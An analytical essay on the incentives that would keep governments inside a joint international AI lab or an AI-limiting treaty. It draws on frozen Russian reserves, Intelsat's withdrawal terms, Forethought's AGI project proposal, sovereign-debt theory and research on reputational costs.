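Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They could act quickly and without help from China or India because the money was already in their own financial institutions. The largest share is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

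Keeping the money frozen costs the punishing states little and even earns income. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported on 30 October 2026 that Euroclear had made €3.6 billion so far that year from investing frozen Russian assets (*Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России*).

Trade sanctions on Russia have been easier to avoid. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that its trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with others. Meanwhile, China and India raised their combined share of Russia's crude oil exports from 26 per cent in 2021 to nearly 75 per cent in early 2023. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than diversion alone would explain, and Yalcin and colleagues raise the possibility, which they did not measure, that this left Russia better off overall.

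For almost four years, all 27 EU governments had to renew the freeze every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. If each renewal had a 95 per cent chance of passing, the chance of eight passing in a row would be about 66 per cent. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, so a single government can no longer end it by refusing to renew. Russia's central bank has since challenged an EU regulation that stops it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear, as the state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

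Governments have been much more reluctant to seize Russian assets than to freeze them. In December 2025 EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using the assets. EU foreign ministers revived the idea of seizure in August 2026, but they accepted in their letter that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*, 2026). In November Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that handing over the assets could bankrupt the company. She put them at about €185 billion, more than 80 per cent of its balance sheet (Moskva 24, *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ*, 2026).

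The freeze probably did little to deter the invasion, because Russia would hardly have left so much money where other states could freeze it if it had expected them to do so. Felbermayr and colleagues report that almost all specialists expected sanctions to hurt Russia but not to make it leave Ukraine. Most still favoured severe sanctions, which might at least discourage other governments from starting a war.

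### What makes a threat credible

A threat is more credible if the penalty takes effect unless somebody stops it. Under both snapback and the indefinite freeze, those who wanted to spare the target had to gather the votes.

An automatic decision to punish is not enough if other states must carry it out. The EU could freeze Russia's reserves without Chinese help, but the UN Security Council could not use snapback to make Russia and China enforce its sanctions on Iran. The most reliable penalty is therefore to withhold something the punishers already control, such as a deposit or access to a service they run. The target must also know about the penalty in advance for it to work as a deterrent.

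A threat to punish is more credible when the penalty costs the punishing state little, and such penalties can still be effective. Felbermayr and colleagues cite a study that found targets more likely to comply with financial sanctions than with trade sanctions. But governments are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, possibly because keeping them costs so little, and a target that expects a permanent penalty has less reason to give in.

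The target's power matters as much as the design of the penalty. Governments are more likely to sanction countries much smaller than themselves, and permanent members of the Security Council can veto UN sanctions against themselves. A weaker state can get similar protection from a powerful friend, as North Korea has since 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports, backed by a coalition led by the United States and China. Such a coalition could put heavy pressure on most countries but would have much more trouble punishing either of its leaders.

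## What would a state give up, and what would it keep, if it left a joint AI lab?

No government can leave a joint AI lab yet, because none is running. The closest to running is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it should start work in the second quarter of 2027. More ambitious labs have only been proposed.

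What a member could take with it if it left determines the value of its outside option, V in the staying condition. For most governments, V is probably still well below the value of membership in a lab that leads the field. The United States is the main exception because it could continue the work almost alone.

### The European lab

Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, describes a non-profit research lab based on open science. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. The governments also plan to provide 100 million AI-chip hours a year on public computers, equal to about 11,400 chips running nonstop.

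The founders intend to use a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form the European Union created in 2022. The rules for this form include neither a right to withdraw nor a penalty for withdrawing. The founders must set out in the consortium's statutes how membership changes and who owns the equipment and intellectual property. Unless they agree otherwise, each member is liable for the consortium's debts only up to the amount that member has contributed. A consortium needs at least three member states, so if all seven founders join, four could leave without breaking that rule.

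Courts can hear disputes between EFAI's members, so EFAI avoids the problem of promises that no court can enforce. But a court can only hold a member to what the statutes require, so if the founders wanted an exit penalty, they would have to write it into the statutes.

A state that left could still read whatever the lab published. It would lose its vote and probably its share of the pooled computing time, though it could presumably take back any national computers it had lent. Publishing openly gives a government little reason to leave with the lab's secrets, but it also prevents the other members from withholding results from a former member.

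Other governments have discussed supervision more than joint ownership. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body would supervise AI development, so a state that left it would have no share in a lab to give up.

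### An Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan for a larger lab is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that many governments founded in 1964, and expects many of the plan's details to be wrong.

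The plan has nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Later investors could buy 23 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing". A country outside the project would qualify if it did not attack a member and did not train very large models without permission. It would then receive some of the profits, paid access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries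 from AI-related trade.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so under the Vienna Convention members would be presumed to have no right to leave. But they must renegotiate the treaty and replace it with a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

Under the current plan, a state that left and trained no large models would apparently remain in good standing. It would lose its votes and its right to buy the most advanced chips, which the plan reserves for members, but it would keep most of the benefits offered to outsiders. A state that left to build its own frontier models would lose the trade as well. The sanction therefore applies to competing with the project rather than leaving it. This seems sensible, because a former member that trains no large models does the others little harm.

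However, members could impose this sanction only with two-thirds of the votes, the threshold for decisions about enforcement and about whether an outsider is in good standing. As a member, the United States could block such decisions with its 52 per cent of the votes, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution against itself. The draft leaves open whether a state that withdraws keeps its shares and votes. Even if the United States lost them, the other members would have to give up AI trade with the world's leading producer to impose the sanction.

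Forethought also proposes technical barriers. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give each of the nine founding members a piece. Decrypting the weights would require at least six of them to agree, so a state that left would hold a piece it couldn't use alone. The other members could still use the model even if three founders left with their pieces.

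Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country could use a kill switch to shut the data centres down. The switches, like the encryption, are meant to guard against defection by the United States, which might take full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI. The switches would help only if the host could not disable them first. A computer also has to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that controls the building is best placed to copy it then.

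The project would own the intellectual property but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. If the United States left, it would probably keep an American contractor's staff and working methods, an advantage Canada or Japan would not have if they left.

### How a member could leave Intelsat

The satellite organisation Intelsat had detailed exit terms, which Forethought did not carry over into its draft. Article XVI of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) let any member leave three months after giving notice, without stating a reason. The departing member lost its votes and its seats on Intelsat's governing bodies on the day the notice arrived. It took on no new obligations, but normally still had to pay its share of contracts that Intelsat had already authorised. Members could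 also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to expel a state that broke the rules.

An accompanying Operating Agreement set the financial terms of leaving. Intelsat owned the satellites, so a member that left could not take one, but it received the value of its investment share. For example, a member with a 5 per cent share of a system worth $400 million would be owed $20 million, paid over several years. If Intelsat had already committed to another $100 million of spending, the member would still owe $5 million towards it.

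A former member also kept any continuing rights it had already acquired. These could include rights to technology, because Intelsat had to secure the right for its members to use inventions from its research. Members could use these inventions free of charge with Intelsat's own satellites, and on "fair and reasonable terms" for anything else. Countries outside the organisation could also apply for satellite capacity at the same rates as members paid.

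A state that left therefore lost little. It gave up its vote and future returns, but got its capital back and could still buy the service. Yet for more than a decade Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers a likely reason. Before Intelsat was founded, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. Their poor outside option did more to keep them in than any exit penalty in the treaty could have.

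The alternatives to Intelsat improved with time. Intelsat began to compete with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Governments could use these without leaving. The 1971 agreement let members set up separate systems, and the assembly of member states could only make recommendations about them. Developed countries gradually lost interest in Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001.

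A joint AI lab could decline in the same way, with members paying their contributions but putting their best people and newest chips into national projects. To prevent this, members would agree under Forethought's plan not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project. Breach therefore matters more than withdrawal, because a government could secretly break that promise without giving notice of withdrawal.

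### Exit from treaties that limit AI

Two recent proposals with explicit withdrawal terms are for treaties that restrict AI development, not for joint labs. Members of these treaties would own nothing jointly, and a state that left would regain its freedom to train large models.

Scher and colleagues propose that a departing state give twelve months' notice and prove that it cannot build dangerous systems. A country with few chips might meet these conditions, but the United States and China could hardly do so without giving up most of their AI industry. The clause would therefore be most restrictive for the two states that others would find hardest to stop.

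Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a treaty that would be much easier to leave. It would cap the computing power used to train a model and last five years, with a possible two-year extension. Before it expired, a state could leave only because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

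Notice periods in the arms treaties that Finke surveys range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also keeps a departing state bound until any war it is fighting has ended.

In a lab, a long notice period gives the other members time to prepare, but it also lets the departing state keep its access while it has a strong incentive to copy what it can. The lab could adapt Intelsat's rule and cut off access to models and code as soon as notice arrived, but a government that planned ahead could still copy them before giving notice.

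### What a former member could take with it

In Bulow and Rogoff's argument, a government that defaults keeps the money it owed, deposits it abroad and no longer needs its lenders. A government that leaves a joint lab would similarly try to keep what it had learned and built there and manage without its partners, but most of these assets lose value much faster than a bank deposit.

| Asset | Could a former member take it? | How fast would it lose value? |
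|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only with a complete, decrypted copy | Within months, as newer models overtake it |
| Methods and code | Yes, in people's heads if not on paper | Over months or a few years, as others publish or find better ones |
| Trained staff | Only those willing to work for it | Slowly if they keep training large models, otherwise quickly |
| Chips on its territory | Yes, unless the others can disable them | Over several years |
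| Money paid in | Only if the treaty promises a refund | Little, if the refund earns interest |
| Future models, votes and pooled computing power | No | Lost on leaving |

The rates in the table are rough judgements. The rate for weights has the best support, because free models offer a comparison. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and several Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. If a state left with a copy of a model as good as the best American ones, anyone could download an equally good one about seven months later, as long as the gap stayed the same and the Chinese models stayed free. A lab that was further ahead would have more to lose, because its weights would keep their advantage for longer.

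Staff may be worth more than weights because they can build the next model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom only some hundreds are critical. They quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. A member state with twenty such people in a joint lab would have a good start on a national lab.

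Researchers can refuse to leave with a departing state, though, so it can't count on withdrawing them as it would a bank balance. The remaining members could offer them jobs and visas. Scher and colleagues describe two precedents. An international centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and a 1992 American law offered visas to as many as 750 of them. If the lab's staff preferred to stay together, the departing government would get fewer researchers than its share of the payroll suggests.

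Chips keep their value longest, but under Forethought's plan a former member could no longer buy advanced ones to replace them, so its computing power would fall steadily behind.

The Bulow–Rogoff argument is weaker when savings lose value quickly. In the earlier example, a country kept the 11 it owed and needed 10 in the following bad year. At 10 per cent interest, it had to deposit only 9.09. If deposits instead lost 30 per cent of their value each year, it would have to deposit about 14.3, which is more than it gained by defaulting. The country can replace its lenders without loss only if its savings keep at least about 91 per cent of their value. A copied model that nobody improves would fall below 91 per cent of its original value within weeks or months.

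A government can avoid this loss if it has enough computing power to use its staff and methods to build newer models. Otherwise, its copy of the model would become outdated, and some of its researchers would look for other jobs.

### The outside option in December 2026

Every government can already get a fairly good substitute for today's best models, whether or not it belongs to a joint lab. It can download a Chinese model such as Kimi and run it on its own computers. A government unwilling to depend on a Chinese model could download an American one or pay a company for access to a closed model. A joint lab that only kept pace with these companies would therefore have trouble keeping its members, because they could get most of what it offered elsewhere.

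These substitutes are less useful to a government that wants to build frontier models itself. The United States and China are seven months apart, so each can train models close to the frontier on its own. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the next country would need a couple more years to catch up.

EFAI shows how far other governments are from doing this. Élysée says no single European country or company could assemble the necessary computing power, money and talent alone. Even EFAI's pooled computing time is modest. If the chips were Nvidia H100s, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a full year's allowance would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a seventh of the 10²⁷ threshold above which Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for a single training run. Newer chips would do several times as much, but EFAI would have to divide the time among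 many experiments.

France or Germany could buy the chips for this on its own. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 11,400 would cost some $360 million. Frontier companies, however, use data centres that can draw a gigawatt of power and house hundreds of thousands of such chips. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for one is twelve months. Forethought expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would be more than almost any country could pay on its own.

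Members therefore have very different outside options. If the United States left Forethought's project, it would have half of the computing power on its soil, probably the contractor, and the world's largest AI industry. Its V might be close to B, or above it if the other members had slowed the project. A country such as Canada or Germany would go from a share in the leading lab to models that are a few months old and controlled by someone else. Its V would be well below B, so it would have reason to stay even without a penalty.

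A delay of a few months matters more when AI progress is faster. Forethought considers a scenario in which better algorithms make AI training 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If the improvement came at a steady rate, a state three months behind would get about one-eighteenth as much training out of the same chips. A government that expected this would value its place in the leading lab far more. The United States might also be more tempted to take sole control, since a short lead could become decisive.

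### Where the comparison with debt breaks down

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a state that defaults can replace its lenders because many competing investors will sell it a savings contract. Buying access to a company's AI model is similar, since the customer pays for a service and the company does not need to trust the customer. But the comparison holds only while rival companies sell access. A joint lab with a monopoly could refuse to serve a former member, which could not buy an equally good model elsewhere. Existing downloadable models would still work, but new ones might stop appearing if their developers had joined the project or agreed not to train large models. So the more complete the lab's monopoly, the worse off a member that cannot train its own models would be if it left.

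A lab also produces something new, while a lender's money is the same as anyone else's. A country that knows its future income can work out whether a deposit will replace a loan, but a government thinking of leaving a lab has to guess what the other members will invent without it. It may leave because it underestimates them, or stay because it expects a breakthrough that never comes.

A lab member also pays first and benefits later, whereas a borrower receives money first and is tempted to default when repayment is due. The member therefore has little reason to leave while the lab is building a model that the member has already helped to fund. The temptation to leave is probably greatest just after the lab finishes a model and before members have to pay for the next one. Under Forethought's proposal, the lab would sell shares in stages to finance successive training runs, which would create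 several such moments. A lab could reduce the temptation by collecting money for the next run before releasing the results of the last one.

Bulow and Rogoff also assume a small country that cannot affect the world market, but a joint lab may have so few members that one departure can change what membership is worth to the rest. If New Zealand left Forethought's project, the others would barely be affected. If the Netherlands left, it could threaten to withhold the machines that chip factories need, so it would have much more bargaining power than its votes alone would give it. If the United States left, little of the project might remain. The other members would therefore offer it a great deal to stay, and it could gain by threatening to leave even if it did not want to go.

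Debtors and creditors can also settle after a default, because the debtor can pay back part of the money. A state that left the lab could not return what its researchers had learned, and nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy of a model. Even if it later rejoined, resumed its payments and accepted all the old rules, it would keep that knowledge.

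## Could the loss of a good name keep a state in the lab?

Finke expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would comply with a treaty limiting AI. He assumes that no member has the technical means to halt another's AI development. Sanctions would still be possible, but the great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors". A good reputation would be worth most to them if states with advanced AI kept gaining from trade with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain.

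Members of a joint lab share models and computing power, so they have more to lose than their reputation. For a state that depends on the lab, the risk of losing access is probably reason enough to stay. A state that could continue alone would need another reason, and fear for its reputation is unlikely to be enough. Reputation may matter more by making other governments willing to impose sanctions together.

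### How much would a lost treaty have to be worth?

The closest evidence on how much leaving a joint lab would damage a state's reputation comes from treaties. In Schmidt's average case, an exit lost the departing state 29 ratifications by its 25 former partners over seven years. If leaving the lab were worth a net $50 billion to a government, the missing ratifications alone would have to be worth about $1.7 billion each to deter it.

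The figure would be higher in a smaller group. If one of the nine founders in Forethought's plan left, its eight former partners would ratify about nine fewer treaties with it over seven years, at Schmidt's average rates. Each treaty would have to be worth about $5.4 billion to offset the gain. A major trade agreement might be worth that much, but most multilateral treaties are not. If the average ratification were worth $100 million, losing even 29 would offset only 6 per cent of the gain.

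These figures illustrate the scale of the problem and are not estimates. Governments that had lost trust in a former partner might also share less intelligence with it or look for another chip supplier, and the UN's treaty register would not record these losses. But at $100 million per ratification, the unrecorded losses would have to be about 16 times the recorded ones to make up the $50 billion.

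### Would a state that left still need partners?

A bad reputation hurts a state only if the state wants something from those who distrust it. The expected loss from a bad name is therefore R times the chance that the state will still need partners after it leaves. If R is 40 and that chance is one in four, the expected loss is only 10.

The state in the first worked example gained 30 by leaving. A reputational loss of 40 would keep it in without sanctions if it thought itself at least 75 per cent likely to need partners later. A loss of 10 would be too small to keep it in. These numbers, too, are only illustrations.

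Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading AI power could do without the others. If AI could do most work, a country could turn its output into more AI workers, and its growth might speed up as its economy got larger. The largest economy would then outgrow the rest. But countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the American share above half, and the United States could then outgrow the others even if it gave up trade.

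Doing so would be expensive at first, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. A government that expected its economy to double every year might accept that loss.

The article is openly speculative and also gives reasons to expect trade to continue. American AI would be most productive when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. American companies would compete to sell there, and their customers would copy what they could.

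In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies over 20 years, one of which started 3 to 24 months ahead. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent of the runs, depending on the length of the lead and how quickly investment responded. In another 20 to 24 per cent, the two economies tended to converge. Sytsma drew the unknown quantities at random from deliberately wide ranges, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, so it cannot show whether the leader would still want to trade. But a state with 99 per cent of the two economies' combined income would probably have little to gain from its partner, even if the partner still had much to gain.

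The prospect of a decisive lead therefore weakens reputation as a restraint just when leaving is most tempting. V rises because the state expects to do well alone, and R falls because it expects not to need anyone else. The threat of trade sanctions weakens for the same reason. A government that expected AI to be an important but ordinary technology would gain less by leaving and would have more use for its good name afterwards.

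### Three kinds of member

The invented figures below show which part of the staying condition matters most for each kind of member.

| Member | Gain from leaving (V − B) | Reputational loss (R) | Expected sanctions (qS) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading power that could continue alone | 30 | 10 | 5 | Leaves |
| Supplier of essential chip-making equipment | 20 | 10 | 25 | Stays, but would leave without the sanctions |
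| Middle-sized state that depends on the lab | −60 | 30 | 10 | Would stay without any penalty |

Sanctions may be the main restraint on a leading power such as the United States. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to persuade the United States to join a shared project, and they could use the same threats to keep it in. They could withhold chips and lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips) or sell them to China instead. They could also stop their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI. Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, likewise argues that these countries have leverage because the United States needs their help against China.

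This leverage would shrink if the United States got far ahead. Suppliers that cut it off would also lose an important customer. Chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a ban on new machines might work too slowly to stop a government that expected to win within months. For these reasons, the expected sanctions in the table are only 5.

A leading power may also fear the race that its departure would start. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this fear without including reputation at all. Two blocs have agreed to limit AI development, and one of them considers secretly breaking the agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to that bloc and winning the race is worth U, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance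 that the first to defect wins if it does not, the bloc keeps the agreement as long as

U × (1 − p) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the bloc will defect only if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 74 per cent.

The model can include reputation as a further loss from defection. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, defection is worth 1.08, so a reputational loss of 0.08 would be enough to prevent it. If winning were worth 2, the loss would have to be 0.44. But a damaged reputation would matter little to the bloc after the race, since a winner would be dominant and hardly need anyone's trust, and a loser would already have nothing. In this model, the danger of the race is the deterrent. That danger lowers V in the staying condition and is not part of R or S.

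For a supplier such as the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, sanctions are a stronger reason to stay than reputation. The supplier might leave if a rival of the lab, such as China, offered it better terms. But ASML's machines contain American and German parts, which the other members could withhold in response. Reputation would help too, because customers who had once lost their supply would have a reason to fund a competitor even after deliveries resumed. A competitor would take years to build, though, so a government in a hurry might ignore that risk. If the supplier left the lab but kept selling to the members on the same terms, they would have little reason to punish it.

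For a middle-sized state such as Canada, losing access matters most. In an interview that Reed published, Anton Leicht argues that most countries without frontier AI will by default bear its risks and miss most of its benefits. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that, if some dramatic predictions about AI come true, these countries could permanently lose the ability to compete in world markets and politics.

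A state in this position would certainly need partners after leaving, so it would lose a lot by damaging its reputation. Reputation is therefore the strongest deterrent to leaving for the member that least needs one. Reputation would matter more if membership lost its value, for example because the United States had taken control of the lab, but other governments might then think the state was right to leave.

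### The case for reputation in a small group

A joint lab would differ from Schmidt's average treaty in ways that could make the reputational loss larger. Members would watch each other closely. A government may hardly notice who has left a treaty with a hundred parties, but in a nine-member lab that government's researchers might work beside those of the departing state. Each member would also bear a larger share of the damage from an exit. Schmidt argues that governments directly harmed by an exit are more willing to bear the burden of retaliating and less likely to leave it to others.

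Schmidt found no clear effect in treaties with few members, but many of those exits probably attracted little attention, so they are a poor guide to a lab that would be both small and prominent. A more serious problem is that a small group may still need the state that left. Governments that needed American chips or money would have a strong reason to overlook a broken promise. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster 2009) makes a similar point about climate treaties, where shutting out a state that missed its targets could do more harm than the breach itself.

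The exit would also be very visible. Schmidt found stronger reactions when the departing state was a major power and when the treaty was an organisation's charter. Both would be true if the United States left a joint lab. But other governments would still have to decide what the exit told them. Brewster describes three ways they could have understood the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay:

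- If it reflected the views of one administration, the next could repair the damage fairly easily.
- If it reflected what American voters would support, repair would take longer and depend on whom they went on to elect.
- If it reflected the freedom that the constitution gives any president, repair might take a change in the system or a long record of restraint.

Schmidt found that partners reacted about equally whether or not the leader changed. This suggests that a president who expected other governments to blame only the current administration would underestimate the damage from leaving the lab. However, Brewster points out that governments may not count harm that will fall on their successors. A president near the end of a term could therefore leave even knowing that the damage would last.

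Governments in a joint lab would probably have many other dealings with one another. EFAI's seven founders all belong to the European Union and bargain there constantly, so a bad name could hurt them in almost every field. When France left NATO's military command in 1966, some of its partners used the occasion to advance plans that it might have resisted. According to Schmidt, Britain revived its bid to join the European Economic Community, and the United States used France's isolation there to push through a round of trade talks. But a departing state can also use its other ties against its former partners. France was still a member of the Community, and de Gaulle vetoed the British application in 1967.

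Distrust may also fail to spread to those other dealings. Downs and Jones argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state's breach of one agreement is evidence about whether it will keep another only if the burdens of keeping the two vary for similar reasons and the state values the second no more than the first.

A joint lab could easily meet the second condition. A government that gave up a place in the world's leading AI project would probably give up many lesser agreements if they became equally inconvenient. The first condition limits the reputational damage. If the government left because it saw a chance to win the AI race, partners would learn a lot about whether to trust it on chips or military AI, but little about whether it would keep a fishing treaty. Brewster adds that a breach in one field can even accompany better behaviour in another. For example,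 a newly elected Green government might break a trade agreement that restricted environmental rules but keep environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor.

A bad reputation may hurt a state most in ways that have little to do with future agreements. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that a state which breaks a security commitment looks dangerous as well as unreliable. Other states may form alliances against it, build up their weapons, or stop helping it informally, for example by denying it their votes at the UN or the use of their military bases. Blandford's examples include Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements, which helped create an alliance system that favoured the United States at the start of the Cold War.

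If a state left a joint lab to race ahead, others might be just as alarmed. This could hurt the state even if it never wanted another treaty, because its rivals would arm against it anyway. The earlier point that reputation matters less to a state that doesn't need partners therefore applies only in part.

But Blandford's argument is about breaches. A lawful exit is a weaker signal because the state has stayed within limits that others accepted. Hostile reactions also deter a state only if its rivals can still harm it, so a government that expected an overwhelming lead might not worry about its rivals' new weapons. It would have more to fear before its lead became overwhelming, when a nuclear-armed rival might attack its data centres.

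### How distrust can lead to sanctions

As Brewster describes Guzman's theory, a government loses nothing by lowering its opinion of an offender, so it can do so without waiting for others. But the loss of reputation may not hurt the offender enough. Sanctions can hurt more, but governments are tempted to leave others to impose them.

A clear breach can help governments act together. Blandford uses the game theory idea of a focal point, something so obvious that people can coordinate around it. When a state crosses a line that everyone has agreed on, each government knows that the others have seen it and will probably draw the same conclusion.

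For example, suppose eight members remain after an exit, and sanctions work only if at least five take part. If each decides independently and has a 30 per cent chance of joining, the chance that at least five join is about 6 per cent. If a shared belief that the exit was unjustified raises each member's chance to 80 per cent, the chance of reaching five rises to 94 per cent.

With S at 50, the expected sanctions rise from 3 to 47, more than enough to stop a leading power that would gain 30 by leaving. Most of reputation's effect here comes through q, the chance of sanctions, rather than R. Willingness of 80 per cent may be unrealistic if the departing state is the United States, since many of the other states rely on it for protection.

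Much therefore depends on why the state leaves. Schmidt expects a state to face less anger for leaving a defunct regional organisation than for abandoning an alliance during a war. If a state left Finke's treaty because of extraordinary events, and its partners agreed that these had occurred, they would have little reason to distrust or punish it, so R and q would both be small. Finke also expects a state to be more likely to violate a treaty that gives it too little freedom, so allowing such exits benefits the group as well.

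The difficulty is that the departing state usually decides for itself whether its exit is justified. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but Finke does not discuss how members should respond to an exit they reject.

Scher and colleagues propose a procedure for disputes about treaty violations, which a joint lab could adapt for exits. Under their draft treaty, a state has five days to answer another member's concerns. If the treaty's Executive Council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The other members promise not to retaliate against a state that takes such action within the rules. Leaving the treaty does not protect a state if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build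 superintelligence.

A joint lab could adopt the quick ruling without the threat of force. If a panel decided within days whether an exit was justified, every member would learn at the same time how the others were likely to view the exit. The panel would help little if the departing state could block its decisions, as the United States could block votes on enforcement under Forethought's plan.

Sanctions can also affect reputation. Outsiders who had paid little attention to an exit might take it more seriously if several governments accepted losses to punish it. But if they thought the exit was justified, they might instead lose trust in the governments imposing the sanctions.

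Members could depend less on outside opinion if they controlled one another's hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless several parties keep approving their use. They also suggest placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if a member withdrew. Either arrangement would let members impose a severe penalty without organising a trade embargo, which would raise both q and S.
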